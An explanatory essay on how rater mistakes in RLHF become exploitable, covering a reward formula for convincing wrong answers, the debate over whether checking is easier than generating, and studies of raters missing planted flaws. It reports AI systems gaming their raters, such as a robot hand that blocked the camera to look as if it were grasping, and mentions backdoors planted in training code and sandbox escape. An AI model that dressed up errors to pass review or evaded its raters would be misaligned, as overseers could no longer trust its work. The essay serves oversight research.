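# When rater errors become exploitable: hard-to-check tasks and models that know more than their raters

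## What does it take for a rater's mistake to be exploited?

Developers train AI models partly on judgments of their answers. A person or another model marks each answer good or bad, and training makes answers like those marked good more common. The method suits tasks such as summarising a report or giving advice, where a good result is easier to recognise than to define in a program. Raters make mistakes because they get tired, overlook errors and favour a confident tone. Many of these mistakes have little effect on the finished model, but others shape it because the model learns to produce the outputs that raters get wrong.

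Most of the terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and receives scores. The *policy* is the model being trained, which produces each possible output with some probability. A *rater* is a human or model that judges the outputs. For some tasks, a program called a *checker* can judge them instead, by running code against a test suite or comparing a number with an answer key. These tasks, chiefly mathematics with known answers and code with tests, are called *verifiable domains*. Many papers call both raters and checkers "verifiers". The *reward* is the score that a rater or checker gives an output.

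### How a rating changes a policy

The best-known way to train on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used on their chatbots by 2023. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps. Developers first sample outputs from an existing model and collect feedback on them, often by showing a rater two conversations and asking which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts how the raters would evaluate an output. Finally, they adjust the policy to raise the average score its outputs get from the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. In practice, they repeat these steps.

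Careless mistakes and consistent biases affect the second step differently. A common kind of reward model scores each output, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that a rater prefers one output to the other. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 90% of the time. The model then learns a gap of about 2.2 points between them (the natural logarithm of 9-to-1 odds). If the raters become careless and flip a coin on every fifth comparison, the better answer wins 82% of the time and the gap shrinks to about 1.5, but the better answer still scores higher. If the raters also choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the model learns to score the longer one about 0.4 points higher, and more ratings from the same people only make that estimate more precise.

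Developers can also use ratings to train a policy without a reward model. A judge model can score each output as the policy produces it, or a developer can train directly on the raters' choices, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. Training directly on the choices removes the errors a reward model makes in imitating the raters, but not the raters' own errors.

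However the reward is produced, a typical training algorithm uses it in much the same way. It samples several answers to a question, compares each answer's reward with the average, and changes the policy's parameters to make the above-average answers more likely. This step doesn't depend on why an answer scored well. If answers with footnotes average a reward of 0.7 and answers without them average 0.6, footnotes become more common, whether or not anyone has checked the sources. "Exploit" need not mean more than this here, so a policy can exploit a rater's mistake without any intention to deceive.

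### Which mistakes add up

The main types of rater error are the *false positive*, accepting a bad output, and the *false negative*, rejecting a good one. A teacher makes a false positive by ticking a wrong sum, and a false negative by crossing out a correct proof because the pupil used an unfamiliar method.

Errors can also be random or systematic. The chance of a *random error* depends only on whether the output is right, as when a tired teacher misreads one exam in twenty regardless of what the pupil wrote. A *systematic error* depends on other features of the task or the output, so it recurs in a pattern. A teacher who accepts doubtful answers when the handwriting is neat makes systematic errors, which pupils can exploit by writing neatly.

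An *exploitable error* is a false positive that the policy can produce often enough, and that raises its reward enough, for training to reinforce it. A systematic error is not always exploitable. For example, a teacher may consistently mark geometry more leniently than algebra, but pupils who cannot choose their questions cannot take advantage of this. Systematic false negatives are not exploitable errors either, but they still do harm, because pupils who keep losing marks for unfamiliar proofs will stop writing them.

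Casper and colleagues divide the problems of human feedback in a way that partly matches the distinction between random and systematic error. They class simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as "tractable" problems, which better practice within RLHF can address. They count the fact that raters can be misled among the "fundamental" problems. The reward model learns from approval, so a policy can gain from any difference between what people approve and what is good. The match is loose because, as they point out, careless raters can make the same mistakes as one another, for instance by preferring evasive answers when their instructions ask for text that meets certain constraints.

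### The argument over noisy labels

A well-known short argument that rater error is dangerous appears in *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that a very powerful AI would kill everyone. Item 20 starts from the premise that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learned faithfully from their ratings would learn these errors too, because the best explanation of how people rate things must predict when they rate things wrongly. That explanation assigns higher scores to outputs that induce error. Yudkowsky argues that a system that learned it perfectly and then maximised it perfectly would kill the operators. He gives a reason in Item 18, where he writes that one way to get a high reward from humans is to deceive, corrupt or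 replace them.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, contains the objection. A character named Simplicia grants that the argument about systematic error sounds plausible as philosophy. She then cites an experiment in which a network learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, which works as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings would cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of performance. Her opponent, Doomimir, responds to another part of her speech and never answers the question. Simplicia herself suggests that the argument and the experimental result might both hold, but for different kinds of systems.

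*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiments. They took standard image datasets, kept every correct label, and added a set number of noisy labels for each one. With 100 random labels per correct label on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network still identified more than 90% of test digits. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels per correct one. Simplicia's figure of twenty matches a harder version, in which some wrong digits appeared more often than others among the noisy labels. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one.

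Counting the labels makes this result less surprising. With twenty uniformly random labels for each clean one, an image has on average three correct labels (the clean one and two random ones that happen to be right) and two labels for each of the nine wrong digits. The correct digit is therefore the most common label, even though wrong labels outnumber correct ones eighteen to three. During training, the random labels pull the network in directions that roughly cancel, while the small surplus of correct labels always pulls the same way. Rolnick and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating an infinitely large batch of training examples. Accuracy then stopped falling as the noise rose, and they concluded that the noise had shrunk the true learning signal without changing its direction. More noise does require more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed 2,000 clean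 labels when each came with ten noisy ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty.

This is strong evidence about the particular kind of error in the experiments. A noisy label could depend on the correct digit but not on the individual image, so no way of drawing a 3 made a wrong label more likely. The paper states as a key assumption that the noise comes from a random process and not from an adversary. The correct label also remained more common than any wrong one. Where most raters share a misconception, the most common label is wrong, and we should expect a network trained on their labels to learn the misconception. On that point, the experiment is consistent with Yudkowsky's premise.

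A further difference matters more for a policy: it writes the answers its raters judge, whereas the digit classifier had no influence over which images appeared in its training data. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between two people about item 20, calls the result adverse selection. Some early answers mislead by accident. Raters catch some of these, and training makes those less likely. Training also makes the ones raters miss more likely, so over time the misleading answers that remain are those that raters fail to catch. The speaker who raises this problem initially hopes to avoid it by collecting all the ratings in advance, on material the policy did not write. He then sees that a reward model built from such ratings would be subject to the same selection when a policy trained against it.

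The label-noise result therefore shows that a large amount of error need not ruin training, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim about predictable error. His conclusion does not follow from that claim alone. Item 20 concerns a system that perfectly learns and perfectly maximises the source of its rewards, and one of the speakers in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, though sympathetic to Yudkowsky, notes that whether ordinary training yields such a system is a separate question. For exploitation, it is enough that training can shift a policy towards outputs its raters wrongly approve, which is a much weaker claim. A few lines of algebra show when to expect that shift.

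### When a convincing wrong answer pays

In a simple model, a policy answers questions and a rater accepts or rejects each answer, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An honest attempt is right with probability p. The rater accepts right answers at rate t and plain mistakes at rate f. The policy can also dress up an answer to convince the rater, for example with a confident tone or an impressive derivation. The rater accepts dressed-up mistakes at rate m.

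The honest policy has an expected reward of

pt + (1 − p)f.

If dressing up costs no accuracy and makes no difference to right answers, the dressed-up policy expects

pt + (1 − p)m.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from dressing up:

**(1 − p)(m − f).**

The factor 1 − p is the probability that an answer is wrong, and m − f is how much more often a wrong answer passes when it is written convincingly. The rate t no longer appears. The policy can get the same gain without detecting which of its answers are wrong, by using a convincing style for all of them.

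Purely random error makes the gain zero. By definition, the chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so the rater accepts mistakes at the same rate however the policy presents them, and m = f. This is true even of a very bad rater. If f = m = 0.5, the rater accepts half of all mistakes, but disguising them doesn't raise that share. The honest reward equals f + p(t − f), so with random error the policy can raise its reward only by raising p, as long as t is greater than f. A small difference between t and f slows learning but doesn't change its direction, and noisy labels had much the same effect on the digit classifier.

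Systematic error can make m differ from f, and the gain then depends on the task. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and t is 0.9 throughout.

| Case | p | f | m | Honest reward | Dressed-up reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and checkable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Hard but checkable | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Hard and poorly checked | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

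The first two rows have the same rater, but the task is harder in the second, so the policy has seven times as many mistakes to make look correct and the gain is seven times as large. The third row keeps the harder task but has a worse rater, and the gain doubles. The acceptance rate in that row rises from 62% to 76% while the policy is still right 30% of the time, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was improving.

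The policy can also earn more reward by becoming more accurate, and each extra point of accuracy is worth t − f. Dressing up gains the policy as much reward as 1.25 extra percentage points of accuracy in the easy case, about 9 in the hard but checkable case, and 35 in the hard and poorly checked case. In that last case, a change of style earns as much reward as raising accuracy from 30% to 65%. Once the policy has made that change, its reward for being right also falls from t − f to t − m. In the last row it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which halves the pressure towards accuracy.

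Three conditions that people often blame for exploitation affect different parts of the formula. The first is *checking difficulty*, the effort and skill needed to judge an output correctly compared with producing a good one. When checking is difficult, plain mistakes pass more often, so f rises. A higher f alone creates no incentive to dress mistakes up, and if nearly everything passes, m can barely exceed f. The incentive arises when difficulty makes a rater rely on surface signs of quality, which a policy can supply. Tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do as well, which lowers p.

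The second condition is a *knowledge gap*, where the policy has facts, observations or expertise that bear on the quality of its output and that the rater lacks. The policy can then make false claims that the rater cannot contradict, or use what the rater cannot see, like a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. Either raises m. The third condition is that the rater's mistakes follow features of the output that the policy controls, which is the difference m − f. Without it, the other two conditions make learning slow or poor but leave nothing to exploit.

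A *capability gap* is the difference in skill on a task between the policy and its rater. It can have opposing effects, because a more skilled policy makes fewer mistakes but may make them more convincing. If p rose from 0.3 to 0.5 in the last row of the table while m rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the gain would rise only from 0.14 to 0.15.

The value of m can also be much worse than a rater's ordinary record suggests, because it is the value for the most effective disguise the policy can find. One speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* similarly argues that a slightly wrong reward does little damage if it is roughly right everywhere, and that the trouble comes from regions where it is badly wrong. The other speaker replies that at twenty he set himself to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and drifted towards lighter, faster books. His measure was imperfect even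 among ordinary books. Both observations fit the formula, since a policy needs only some reachable kind of output, strange or familiar, for which m exceeds f.

### What the formula leaves out

The gain is an incentive, but training may never act on it. A training algorithm can reinforce only outputs that the policy actually produces, so a disguise that never appears in the samples gets no reward, however well it would have worked. Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. For the difference in reward to reach twice its standard error, it would take roughly 11,500 ratings of each style in the easy case, 380 in the hard but checkable case and 85 in the last. Training doesn't run this test, and a slight advantage can build up over many updates, but chance and other pressures overwhelm a weak signal more easily. One of those pressures is the penalty that Casper and colleagues include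 in the third step of RLHF. If a disguise would take the policy far from the reference model, the gain has to exceed the penalty.

The formula also assumes that dressing up is free. A policy that spends its effort on persuasion may get more answers wrong. If accuracy falls by an amount c, the gain becomes

(1 − p)(m − f) − c(t − m).

In the easy case, dressing up answers raises expected reward only if it lowers accuracy by less than about 1.4 percentage points. The limit is 10 points in the hard but checkable case and 70 points in the hard and poorly checked case. In the poorly checked case, the honest policy is right only three times in ten, so dressing up raises expected reward no matter how much accuracy is lost. A policy that dressed up every answer and was always wrong would have an expected reward of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the honest policy. If the checker rejected every wrong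 answer, with f and m both at zero, the always-wrong policy would have an expected reward of zero.

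## When is checking an answer as hard as producing one?

The acceptance rates in that formula depend on how well a rater can check an answer, and for some tasks checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku can mean trying many combinations of digits, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeats in each row, column and box. The gap is far larger for factoring. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a blog post, describes someone multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking another person to recover them. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the right pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

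### The case for easy checking

Such problems belong to a class that computer scientists call NP. Roughly, it contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, the question of whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is the evidence. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given any evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, although nobody has proved it. If they do, then for some questions a computer can check the evidence quickly, but no method can find it quickly in every case.

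In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues that "evaluation is easier than generation" is a very general principle that holds well beyond formal problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and companies judge their employees in a fraction of the time the work takes. Leike relies on the principle because he wants people, with help from AI, to supervise models about as capable as the AI helping them. If evaluating is easier than generating, the people and their AI helpers keep an advantage over the models they supervise.

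Leike gives figures for academic peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, might take over 1,000 hours to write, while its reviewers spend about twelve hours on it in total. Yet when the conference tested its own process, committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so the reviews do carry information, but less than the 77% figure suggests. Agreement also measures only consistency, and two committees can share the same mistaken taste. Leike limits the claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

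Jason Wei, an AI researcher, ties easy checking directly to training. His "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely, which he calls low noise;
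- the check can rank solutions by quality.

People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests saves a programmer from reading code line by line. But Wei doesn't think checking is always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

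A check can meet Wei's low-noise condition on ordinary answers and still have a high m. This is true of one of his examples, that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies to it

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the general principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition comes from problems in NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Examples drawn from NP are therefore already selected for easy checking, and they show only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy, which he calls a less impressive claim.

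He then gives a problem outside NP for which checking an answer is harder than producing one. The task is to write a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints a single word and ends will do. But no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it stops, which is a classic result in computer science.

One commenter prefers to reverse the factoring example and ask for a number with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can produce one by multiplying two primes, but a checker who receives only the product would have to factor it to be sure. Checking is easy if the producer also supplies the factors.

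A commenter on a later Wentworth post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, explains that producers often have this advantage because they can stay within methods they understand, while checkers have to deal with whatever they're given. For example, writing code in a familiar style is often easier than working out whether someone else's code is correct.

The main reply to Wentworth is that a checker can refuse difficult cases. A commenter compares the halting example to the task "Make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall". A producer can just make a 12-inch pile. A checker would need very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall" to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a checker can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Websites avoid a similar problem by letting users format text with a few simple codes, because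 deciding whether arbitrary web code is harmless is much harder.

Another commenter says Wentworth misunderstands "verify", which in complexity theory means checking a proof of an answer. The producer in the halting example supplies no proof. If the checker requires one and rejects any that is too hard to follow, checking becomes easy again.

Defenders of the post answer that borderline cases are only part of the problem. A producer may be looking for cases that fool the checker, and those cases won't look borderline to the checker. The defenders add that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The first commenter replies that if a single error were punishable by death, nobody would be competent to write papers either. On this view, delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

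That standard works better for people than for a policy. An accountant may stay honest at a one-in-five risk of exposure because the punishment could be prison. The earlier formula has no such punishment, but developers could add one. In the hard and poorly checked case, dressed-up mistakes pass 70% of the time and plain ones 50%, so an extra penalty of more than two-thirds of a point for each dressed-up mistake the rater catches would remove the gain. But the rater would have to tell dressed-up mistakes from plain ones. Applying the same penalty to every rejected answer would only rescale the reward, leaving the benefit of dressing up mistakes unchanged relative to the benefit of being accurate.

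Wentworth shows that no general law makes checking easier than producing. Leike's argument never needed one, and he gives exceptions himself, such as the fact that signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. The replies show that a checker who can refuse unclear answers or demand evidence may be able to stick to easy cases. But the checker has to notice which answers are unclear, and refusing them means refusing some good ones, which lowers t. A commenter on the later post distinguishes outputs that leave a reviewer unsure, which the reviewer can send back, from outputs that the reviewer confidently misreads. The commenter thinks good reviewers rarely misread outputs, but misreadings are the cases that matter for exploitation, since a successful disguise makes an answer look clear.

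### Easy, or only easier?

In that later post, from 2024, Wentworth tries to identify where he disagrees with Paul Christiano, the lead author of an early paper on learning from human preferences. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy in some sense, so people can safely delegate a great deal to AI, including alignment research. He doesn't claim that Christiano would put it this way.

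Wentworth argues for the opposite view using the objects in his house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it deeply, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to.

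One commenter points out that anyone can find a way to improve anything with enough effort, so the question is how much effort it takes. Buyers put in far less effort than manufacturers and can still choose products that make their lives better. When the commenter looks into popular products, they mostly find good features that had gone unnoticed.

A reply on Wentworth's side argues that most real problems lie outside NP and gives several examples. Someone shopping for a refrigerator can't write down a test for which one best serves their long-term values. Someone who reads a biology paper may not have enough information to tell whether its main result is true. A hundred workers each build one part of a product that fails if any part fails. Even after it fails, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether that connector was to blame.

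Another commenter objects that the refrigerator has little to do with NP. Complexity theory classifies precisely defined problems by how much computation they need, and nobody has precisely defined the refrigerator problem. The objection seems right, and it weakens the formal argument on both sides. Neither the belief that P and NP differ nor the halting problem helps much in deciding whether a person can judge a travel plan or medical advice.

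The exchange also conflates the claim that checking is easy with the claim that checking is easier than producing. Someone who misses every flaw in a refrigerator would still find it far easier to judge one than to build one. If Wentworth is right about household goods, his examples show that checking is not easy, but not that it is as hard as producing. The first claim matters more for training on ratings, because a rater who spends an hour on a report that would take a month to write may still approve the mistakes that raise m above f.

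### Four sources of difficulty

Some answers are hard to check only because checking takes too long, and in those cases a developer can pay for more time. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of transcripts of people using AI, found that thoroughly reviewing a single transcript can require extensive research. Such a review is often feasible only with help from AI, so the researchers supervised two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as annotators. The models disagreed on 6% of cases under the method the researchers chose, though they could both be wrong where they agreed.

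Extra time helps much less when a rater lacks expertise. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI system that writes code for training another model. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour they can trigger later, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A rater who doesn't know this could read every line and miss the flaw. Developers can hire specialists, but someone has to know which kind of specialist is needed to check the answer.

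Other answers, such as Wei's diet or an economic policy, can be checked only once their results are known. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. Training usually needs a score long before the results come in, so the rater has to judge how well a plan is likely to work. A model can then score higher by making its plans sound promising. The hundred workers' failed product is a more extreme case, since even the outcome doesn't reveal who made the mistake.

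Finally, people may disagree about what counts as good. Leike reports that labelers on OpenAI's tasks agreed with each other 70–80% of the time. Specialists disagree too. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged points from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The researchers had a model, GPT-5.4, predict where two experts would agree, and examined 50 cases in which it confidently predicted agreement but the experts disagreed. When the dispute is about facts, one of the experts is wrong. When it is about how much a weakness matters, there may be no single correct rating, and the policy learns the preferences of whoever rated the answer.

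These difficulties often occur together. A rater judging a proposed treatment for a rare disease may need medical training, days of reading and the results of a trial that nobody has run. Even then, the rater may have to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

### Why hidden flaws are harder to find than accidental ones

A rater who catches most ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer once training has selected for answers that pass. Suppose 80% of a policy's flawed answers contain an obvious flaw, which the rater catches 95% of the time, and the other 20% contain a subtle flaw, which the rater catches 20% of the time. The rater catches 80% of flawed answers overall, but four in five of the flawed answers that pass contain subtle flaws. If the policy's flawed answers shifted to that mix, the rater would catch only 35% of them. After another round of selection, the rate would fall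 to about 21%, even though the rater is as careful as before.

These invented numbers illustrate the adverse selection described in the dialogue on biased ratings. Ordinary training changes the mix more gradually. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* raises the same problem for Leike's plan of having AI do alignment research. Another commenter replies that it is very unclear how much this matters in alignment research, because that depends on the field's technical details. Leike accepts that inputs built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, but thinks evaluating them might still be easier than producing them.

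Serious flaws in a large code change can be hard for a reviewer to catch. Suppose a policy submits 3,000 new lines for a website where people store private documents. One function takes a document number from a request and returns that document. It checks that the user has logged in, but not that the document belongs to that user. The site passes its ordinary tests, yet any logged-in user can read other people's documents by changing the number. A hurried reviewer may skip the function, and one without security experience may read it and see nothing wrong. The site's owners may not discover the flaw until someone exploits it.

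To approve the change as secure, a reviewer has to rule out a hole in every function, for every possible request. Suppose there are 60 functions, and the reviewer has time to examine 20 of them closely enough to find any hole. If there is one hole, left by accident and equally likely to be in any function, the reviewer has a one in three chance of finding it, whichever 20 they choose.

Now suppose the reviewer always examines the 20 longest functions. Training reinforces the changes that pass, so the remaining holes tend to be in short functions, where this reviewer never finds them. A reviewer who chose 20 functions at random would still find one hole in three, wherever the holes were. Choosing at random misses as many accidental holes as choosing the longest functions, but the policy gains nothing from a hole's location, so m stays equal to f.

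Once somebody points to the faulty function, the reviewer can log in as one user, request another user's document and confirm the hole within minutes. A claim that a hole exists therefore resembles a problem in NP, because it comes with evidence that is quick to check, whereas a claim that no hole exists has no such evidence in general. The commenter with the sand pile considers this asymmetry very important, since AI systems could point out the holes. Another commenter objects that finding and fixing one problem after another never shows that none are left.

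They also argue over whether some flaws stay hard to recognise even after someone points them out. The optimistic commenter looked at entries in a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. A critic replies that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. The optimist answers that software offers a way to settle this, because someone who claims to have found a hole can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

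That answer assumes that the reviewer can run the code. Leike considers code that might break out of its restricted environment. A reviewer should not run such code before checking it, and he writes that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Checking the code could therefore be harder than producing it, even for a skilled programmer.

### How many mistakes human raters miss

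Researchers can measure how often raters miss mistakes by planting some. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommends taking a real answer, adding a flaw to a copy, showing each rater only one version at random, and seeing whether the rater finds the flaw. The method supplies a known right answer for tasks that otherwise lack one. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, or may leave traces that give them away.

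*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with planted flaws. People summarized one aspect of a passage, such as its setting, and then wrote deliberately misleading summaries with a hard-to-detect flaw. Other people listed every fault they could find. They had no time limit, and their instructions were to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. They found the planted flaw in 27% of cases without help (with a standard error of 5 points) and in 45% when they could also see criticisms written by a model.

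The researchers say that summaries of this kind are not very difficult for people to evaluate, and the task took readers up to about ten minutes. The instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have lowered the number of flaws they found. With help from the model, readers reported more errors at every level of severity. Reports of minor errors increased the most, but the increase in critical errors suggests that unaided readers had missed some serious faults. However, the readers rated severity themselves, and the people who wrote the misleading summaries considered only about 70% of the criticisms valid, whether or not the readers had help.

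The same experiment tested whether a model is better at judging answers than at producing them. Saunders and colleagues sampled two answers from a model, had it choose the one it judged less likely to contain a flaw, and compared that choice with the model's average answer. In a separate test, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person or a program determined how serious the criticism was. The researchers then chose the answer with the less serious criticism.

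In every task that the model could do at all, the answers it judged best were better than its average answer, which supports Leike's principle for these models. With summaries, choosing by the model's judgment gave better answers than choosing by its critiques, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew larger. The models seem to have detected flaws that their critiques didn't convey to people. Judgment also worked better than critiques on a logic puzzle in NP, but worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The researchers warn that a model judging summaries might rely on clues such as a particular writer's style. Leike later called the gap surprisingly small, but worried that it didn't shrink with model size.

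*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) separates two of the four difficulties, time and expertise. Non-experts answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Another group had five minutes per question to answer questions about short stories that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help, the non-experts scored 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the stories. Random guessing would give 25%.

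Those figures come from only four people per task. A fifth person in each group scored far higher (84% and 89%), but the researchers excluded both because they wanted participants who lacked something the model could provide. Including them would raise the averages to about 62% and 57%. The experiment also measured how well people answer questions, and someone who can't answer a legal question may still notice a bad argument for one of the options. The scores are therefore a more direct measure of how much knowledge or time people lacked than of how many wrong answers they would approve.

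*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) tested whether raters' mistakes depend on something a policy can control, which the evidence so far doesn't show. It varied how assertive and how complex a model's answers were. People preferred more assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted which errors they marked, even though marking specific errors might seem more objective than giving an overall preference. The overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. A confident tone can therefore help a false statement get past a rater, which is the difference between m and f.

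Experts checking newer systems also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI judge that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in the judge's output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. In the earlier formula, t was 0.90 and f was 0.56, close to the values invented for the hard and poorly checked case. The experts also often saw a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the judge's output contained a planted error, compared with 17% where it was correct. If training had used their ratings, it would have missed much of what they noticed.

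Error rates in routine annotation are lower but still substantial. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data and were right in about two-thirds of cases. Those with a less favourable attitude to AI did better overall, because they left fewer mistakes uncorrected, although they also changed more correct labels. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), people classified how research papers had obtained their data, and other people checked the results. When the researchers rechecked 100 of these labels with a model's help, they found that 26% were still wrong. The annotators had often overlooked fine details.

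Knowing what to look for can matter as much as skill. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people experienced in evaluating language models chose the better of two answers in 100 cases, following a written list of criteria. They were right 92% of the time when a person had written the criteria and 61% when a model had, where guessing would give 50%. This supports Wentworth's point about buyers who don't know what deserves their attention. The test is artificial because the annotators had to follow the criteria even when their own judgment might have served them better.

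Replacing the human rater with a model leaves the same kind of problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 judged 908 points from the scientific reviews, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the experts'. It called 41 points incorrect that both experts considered correct, and 13 points correct that both considered incorrect. It also made a systematic error, in that it was more likely to dismiss a point on partial evidence when a human had written it than when an AI had.

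## What changes when the policy knows more than the rater?

Raters would have caught some of the mistakes in those experiments with more time or closer attention. Neither helps much when the policy has information that the rater lacks. A policy can know more than its rater about what happened, the subject, or how the rater judges. Here, "know" means only that the information affects what the policy does, whether or not the policy understands it.

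A simulated robot hand gave an early example of the first kind of gap. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a project with DeepMind in which a policy began by moving at random and learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

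On a flat video, a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it. Raters needed more information to tell the two apart, and they couldn't have got it by replaying the clip more carefully. Positions that looked like grasping earned more reward, so they became more common, and this didn't require the policy to represent a camera or a viewer. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

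A rater can also see everything and still lack the expertise to judge it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted proof that the rater is not competent to assess. Suppose one step of the proof changes the order of the terms in an infinite sum. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … comes to about 0.69, but the same terms in a different order can add up to any number. A rater who has studied infinite series would question this step, but one who hasn't will accept it however often they reread it, because reordering never changes a finite sum.

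The third kind of gap concerns the rater's own habits, as with the reviewer who always examined the 20 longest functions in a code change. Reading those functions twice as carefully would not reveal a flaw in a short one. Training can fit a policy to this habit even if the reviewer has never noticed it and the policy contains no description of the reviewer. The remedy for this gap is for the rater to become less predictable.

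### When the rater guesses what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the robot-hand problem mathematically. A policy moves through a sequence of states, such as the condition of a computer after each command. Each state has a reward, and the sum of the rewards is the sequence's true value. The policy sees every state, but the rater sees only observations, such as a log file, and different sequences can produce the same log.

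The rater doesn't know which sequence produced the log, so they form a belief that assigns a probability to each possible sequence. They value the log at the average true value of these sequences, weighted by their probabilities. If the rater thinks the log is equally likely to come from a success worth 10 or a failure worth 0, they value it at 5.

In other respects this rater is almost ideal. They know what they want, never tire, and supply unlimited comparisons. Their choices between logs follow the rule that common reward models assume. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect real problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive. The developers' only mistake is to fit the reward model as if the rater had seen everything. With enough data, the reward model learns exactly how good each sequence looks to the rater, so the policy it scores highest is the one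 that looks best to the rater on average.

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. For any sequence, and for the average over everything a policy does,

rated value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

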